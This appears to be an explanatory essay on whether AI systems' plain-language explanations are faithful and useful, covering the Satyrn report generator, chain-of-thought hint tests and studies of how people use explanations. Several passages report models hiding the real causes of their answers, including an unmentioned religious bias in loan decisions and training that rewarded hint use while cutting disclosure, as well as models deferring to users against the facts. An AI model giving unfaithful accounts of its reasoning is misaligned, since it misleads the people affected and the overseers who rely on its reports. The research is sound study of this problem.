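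The comparison with Code Interpreter has weaknesses too. The people who built Satyrn graded the claims against facts Satyrn supplied, though they checked the data whenever a rival system's report disagreed. Code Interpreter ran on only five of the eight domains because the other files were too large for it, and the researchers often had to repeat a prompt before it produced a report. Satyrn also already had blueprints for all three report types.

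The models are also at least two years old. Current models write database queries far better than GPT-4 did in 2024, so the 57 percent doesn't indicate how well they would do. The group does not seem to have repeated the experiment with newer models. *ClaimDB* (2026) is a benchmark for a related task, checking claims against large databases. One of its examples is Donald Trump's statement about crime in Washington, which anyone can compare with a single file of police records. Checking a claim is different from writing a report, but automatic checking would be useful for Satyrn, since Sterbentz and colleagues had to check every claim by hand and list automating this as future work.

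### Errors after the calculation

A language model can still misinterpret facts that Satyrn has calculated correctly. For a report on Lake County, Satyrn gave Mistral-7B sentences stating that 8.74 percent of residents were poor in 2010 and that the average for large counties was 12.28 percent. The model copied both figures correctly but wrote that Lake County had started above the average. In another report, it was given the fact that Los Angeles had the 15th highest rents of 538 regions, and concluded that the city was in the "middle range".

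The Oregon report contains a subtler mistake. It gives 158.82 acres as the national average, but that figure is the average of 50 state medians, not the average size of an American fire.

The template sentences can also mislead. One says that the change in Lake County was greater "than for all other Countys", which implies that no other county had a larger change. Satyrn had actually compared Lake County's change with the change in the average. A report that repeated the sentence would have been wrong, but the grading rules would have counted it as factual because the sentence was in the prompt.

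The data may also be wrong. In the Los Angeles example, the region with the highest rent is Glenwood Springs, Colorado, at $28,465 a month, about six times the figure for the next region. That looks like an error in the source, and an analyst would probably have checked it. The language model described the figure as "staggering" without flagging a possible error. Guaranteeing the facts, as Hammond spoke of doing in 2023, therefore requires accurate data as well as correct arithmetic.

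### Satyrn and the three levels of transparency

Satyrn does well by Hammond's lowest standard, auditability, until the language model writes the report. If an official in Oregon disputes the fourth place, an engineer can look up the template sentence, the plan and the query, and run the query again. But Satyrn keeps no link between a sentence in the final report and the facts behind it. Sterbentz and colleagues added coloured highlighting to their examples so that readers could match the two. In Quill, an engineer could in principle trace each sentence back to the facts behind it.

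A ranking report comes close to articulation, Hammond's middle level, because it names the measure and gives the figures that put Oregon fourth. This information gives readers reason to believe the ranking, but it doesn't explain why Oregon's fires are large. It also wouldn't explain another system's decision, such as a credit model's refusal of a loan.

Satyrn can answer some versions of "What about X?" Someone who objects that the ranking should cover only recent years can send a new request with a different filter, and Satyrn will calculate a new answer rather than make up a plausible one. In the 2024 version the request had to be in a structured format, so most of the people Hammond wants to help would have needed someone to write it for them. Satyrn also couldn't answer a question about drought unless the database had a column for rainfall. And if a tenant in Los Angeles asked why the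 report had put the city in the middle range, the plan and the query would show only that it ranked 15th, because the mistake happened inside the language model, which is as opaque in Satyrn as anywhere else.

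## Whether plain-language explanations are true and useful

If the tenant in Los Angeles asked the language model itself why it had written "middle range", the reason it gave would probably sound sensible, but it might not be the real one. Hammond's argument needs explanations with two properties that fluent writing doesn't ensure. They have to be faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced the output, and they have to help people accept more of the right outputs and reject more of the wrong ones. The researchers who have tested for these properties do not discuss Hammond, and most study language models, which he did not have in mind when he wrote his rule in 2017.

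Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether readers find an explanation clear and convincing. An experiment with a loan application shows that the two can differ widely. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, act as a loan officer and assess two versions of an application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion.

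Like the imagined bank letter about a fall in income, the refusal is clear and persuasive, and its figures are correct, but it gives a false explanation of why this applicant failed and the other succeeded. The applicant could not discover this, because he would see only his own letter.

One changed decision could be chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the comparison on 2,500 applications. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 extra approvals. It mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

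### Planting a reason and looking for it

Many language models now write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To find out whether these steps are faithful, researchers plant a cause and look for it in the text. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The usual score is

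faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers.

If a model switches on 30 questions and acknowledges the hint on 12 of them, its rate is 40 percent.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) made this test well known. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the paper tested six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young also reports that when training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

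Young then ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Hints led the models to switch answers 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models, with no clear relation to model size, and it also varied with the kind of hint.

| Content of the hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
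| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These figures look much better than Anthropic's, but part of the difference comes from the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge, another language model, was more lenient about what counted as an acknowledgement. When he switched to a combination of keyword matching and three other judges, the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. One model moved from seventh place to first. Readers therefore need the exact hints and the grading rule to interpret a rate from a single test.

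Hammond's users would mostly read the final answer, which discloses much less than the reasoning behind it. By a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) similarly reports that in 55.4 percent of 10,506 cases where a model switched its answer, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Some of these omissions may be ordinary shortening rather than concealment, but a customer who reads only the answer misses the same information either way.

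In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their reasoning mentioned the hint in the question in 20.7 percent of trials. This figure isn't comparable with Young's, because Mehta counted every trial, and a model that ignores a hint has little reason to mention it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. When instructed to report any hints, they did so in 100 percent of trials, but they also reported hints in 68.2 percent of questions that contained none. A bank that ordered its system to disclose every influence might therefore get many false disclosures.

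Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and they almost always replied that they had. Mehta concludes that the models see hints and choose not to report them. But the question was leading, and the models could reread the hint before replying, so their replies are weak evidence of whether they noticed it the first time.

The loan experiment is valuable because planted hints are artificial, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues changed details that real applications contain. They tested seven models on loans, hiring and university admissions, and every model responded to something its reasoning did not usually cite. The shifts were small, from about 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and those for gender all favoured women. Two of Google's Gemma models were also more likely to approve loan applications written in a formal tone. The researchers treat each result as a reason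 for further checks, not proof of discrimination, because some of these factors might be legitimate and an edit meant to change one detail can change others.

Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, and the rates vary too much between models to predict a new model's rate. Developers may also be able to raise the rate. *CRoS* (2026) describes a way of training models to reason more faithfully and tests it with misleading hints on open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

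### Can a model report its own reasons?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the way these models work prevents them from explaining their own outputs. When a user asks a model to explain an output, it predicts the explanation one word after another, as it did the output. It cannot look up the training data, numerical settings or internal activity that led to the output, so the explanation cannot be a report of them. Sarkar calls such a text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. His example is the New York lawyers who submitted invented cases from ChatGPT to a court. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was and that legal databases contained it.

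Sarkar's "cannot" is probably too strong. The same network processes the question again when it generates the explanation, so a sentence that influenced the answer could also influence the explanation and appear in it. The argument also fits less well when the model generates its reasoning first, because those steps can then influence the answer. But Sarkar is right that nothing in the procedure forces the explanation to match what caused the answer.

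Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, extend the criticism to reasoning that comes before the answer. They set a higher standard for faithfulness than the hint test does: the steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must disclose all the relevant causes. Models fail this standard in several ways. One wrote that the long side of a triangle was 16, then used the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning a correction. Researchers who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the sum, but when asked about its method, the model described carrying the one. Barez and colleagues still support using chains of thought for communication, but they object to treating them as sufficient evidence of how a system reached its answer. About a quarter of the 1,000 recent papers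 they examined treated them that way.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A network performs a vast number of calculations at once, so any short text about them must leave things out. They had three small models answer each question repeatedly, and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts that followed the hint also mentioned it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the rate was almost 90 percent for one model and below 50 percent for the other two. When the hints were tags or black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the rate. They also found that a hint can influence the answer by slanting the reasoning that leads to it, even when that reasoning never mentions the hint.

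The distinction between an unfaithful explanation and an incomplete one matters to researchers, but it is little help to someone refused a loan. The applicant gets only one letter, and if it leaves out the factor that decided the case, the applicant will work on the wrong problem either way.

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, try to build the connection that Sarkar finds missing. Like Quill, their model does its analysis before it writes prose, starting with a compact list of intermediate decisions. The software then runs the model twice from that list, once for the answer and once for the explanation, so the model cannot tailor either text to the other.

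In one experiment, researchers trained models on real American mortgage applications and invented approval rules. For one applicant, the model was given the list "1,0,0,0,1" and wrote that the loan exceeded 79 percent of the property's value, income was below $110,000, the applicant was 34 or younger, and debts were at most 40 percent of income, so the lender would issue the mortgage. An applicant could act on such an explanation, for example by objecting to the use of age.

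When the researchers trained one model to write both the answer and the explanation without the list, the two gave the same verdict in 82 to 88 percent of cases. With the list, they agreed in every case for all five models. In a harder test with abstract numbers, the models gave the right answer only 72 to 88 percent of the time, but the explanations almost always contained the same errors as the answers. This is a good sign, since a faithful explanation of a bad decision should show what went wrong. When Cahlik and colleagues changed entries in the list at random, nearly all the changes carried through to both texts, which is evidence that the list controlled them.

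These were fairly small models imitating rules that the researchers already knew. A lender would need such rules to produce correct lists for training, and if it had them, it could run them as ordinary software instead. The method also can't rule out an influence on the list itself. If a sentence about religion changed one of the entries, the answer and the explanation would still agree.

### What readers do with explanations

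Even a faithful explanation may not help people make better decisions. An early experiment tested a product Hammond might have sold, a machine-written account of a credit refusal. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, trained a neural network on German credit records and used a tool called LIME to estimate how much each detail of one application had counted for or against it. LIME fits a simpler model to the network's behaviour on similar applications, so its figures are approximations. Of 39 people, 16 saw the figures in a table and 23 read a computer-generated text based on them.

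The readers of the text rated their own understanding at 4.35 out of 5, against 3.63 for the people with the table. On factual questions, the text readers were better at judging whether the decision had been close, but the table readers were better at picking out the details that had counted in the applicant's favour. The text covered all nine details, which Forrest and colleagues thought was too many. They had deliberately chosen an application that the network had wrongly refused, but they did not ask anyone whether the refusal deserved a challenge. They later suggested that as a better question.

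Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, says that a good explanation should serve a definite purpose, use ideas its audience knows, connect the facts into a narrative, and state any uncertainty or weakness in the data. He gives the example of John, who has smoked a pack a day for 50 years and has a 6 percent risk of lung cancer within six years, according to a statistical model. The most accurate explanation lists every input, including John's schooling. A more readable one tells him that he may develop cancer because of his smoking, even though he has no family history of it. Reiter admits that this describes the model less accurately, because the model combines all the inputs and nothing in that calculation corresponds to "even though".

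His example shows a problem with articulation, Hammond's middle level. Choosing a few features and linking them makes the text easier to follow, but it can make the explanation less faithful, even when nobody means to mislead.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, doubt that faithfulness matters much for individual decisions. They argue that an explanation helps only if it lets people check the answer. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. If it also draws the route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. A list of the features that influenced the system doesn't let people check its answer this way.

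Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether people with AI advice did better than either the people or the AI alone. People with advice did better in the five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed checking. They did not do better in 21 of the others, and in the remaining three they did equally well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking.

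Lending was among the tasks where explanations failed, because no letter can show today that an applicant will repay over the next ten years. But the applicant can check whether the bank has the right income figure, and a faithful letter would show whether that figure affected the decision. Fok and Weld limit their argument to the person making the decision and accept that faithful explanations may help engineers find faults.

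More recent experiments with language models mostly support their pessimism. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each person assessed 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time. Written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, but that difference could be due to chance.

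The explanations improved people's decisions overall, but mainly by making them agree with the AI more often, which helps when the AI is usually right. Even the group with the most information was right only 66.9 percent of the time, less often than if they had accepted all of the AI's advice.

Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. People followed the advice more when the verdicts agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had designed the study so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. When the verdicts conflicted, people hardly changed their behaviour. Hammond wants systems to present alternatives so that users will think again, but showing users the disagreement did not have that effect here.

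Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice bad reasoning. They showed each of 800 people a picture, an AI system's moral judgement of a scene, and a chain of thought. They had inserted one error into most of the chains of thought. People reported an error in 69 percent of those with a contradiction, 66 percent of those with an invented detail, and only 39 percent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5 percent of those that had none. A confident tone made people less likely to notice problems, and their trust in the system was closely tied to whether they agreed with its judgement.

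The hint tests also reveal omissions. Park's participants had the picture and could work out what was missing. A loan applicant who doesn't know that religion affected the decision is even less likely to notice that the explanation leaves it out. Stating doubt openly may help more than giving further reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points to evidence that explaining why a model is unsure can reduce people's overreliance on it.

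### Hammond's three levels and a fluent model

A language model can convincingly imitate all three of Hammond's levels. A saved chain of thought serves as the logic trace that auditability requires only if the answer depended on the recorded steps. An auditor can test this by changing a step and running the model again from that point, as Cahlik and colleagues did. If the answer never changes, the record is of little use. Satyrn's figures don't need this test because an engineer can check them against the database.

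Articulation is the easiest level to imitate because language models are good at naming two or three important features in clear English. Claude Sonnet 4 did this in both versions of the loan decision. A bank or regulator, though not an applicant, could test whether the named features affected the decisions by submitting thousands of paired applications. If debt was the reason for refusals, lowering the applicant's debts should produce more approvals. Changing a feature that the explanations never mention, such as religion or postcode, should make no difference.

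A language model meets part of the highest level, explain and consider. If the clerk in the fraud example asks about the $10,000 cap on orders, the model can explain why the cap matters and suggest giving the invoices less weight, because its training text covers enough about business. The clerk can judge that suggestion on its merits. Sarkar also thinks model-written arguments for and against an answer can help people think critically, provided nobody presents them as the model's actual reasons. Hammond ranked this level above the other two, but a language model can hold the conversation without a reliable audit trail.

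The model may also withdraw an alert for the wrong reason. In one of Mehta's experiments, models chose a wrong answer 45.5 percent of the time after reading that a user who was usually right believed it. The model might similarly defer to a clerk who asks "What about X?" in a doubtful tone. The company could test for this by raising both good and irrelevant objections and checking that the model withdraws the alert only for the good ones.

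Passing all these tests would not show that the explanations help the clerks catch more fraud. To find out, the company would have to give the clerks both correct and mistaken alerts, some with explanations and some without, and count how many of each kind they accept.
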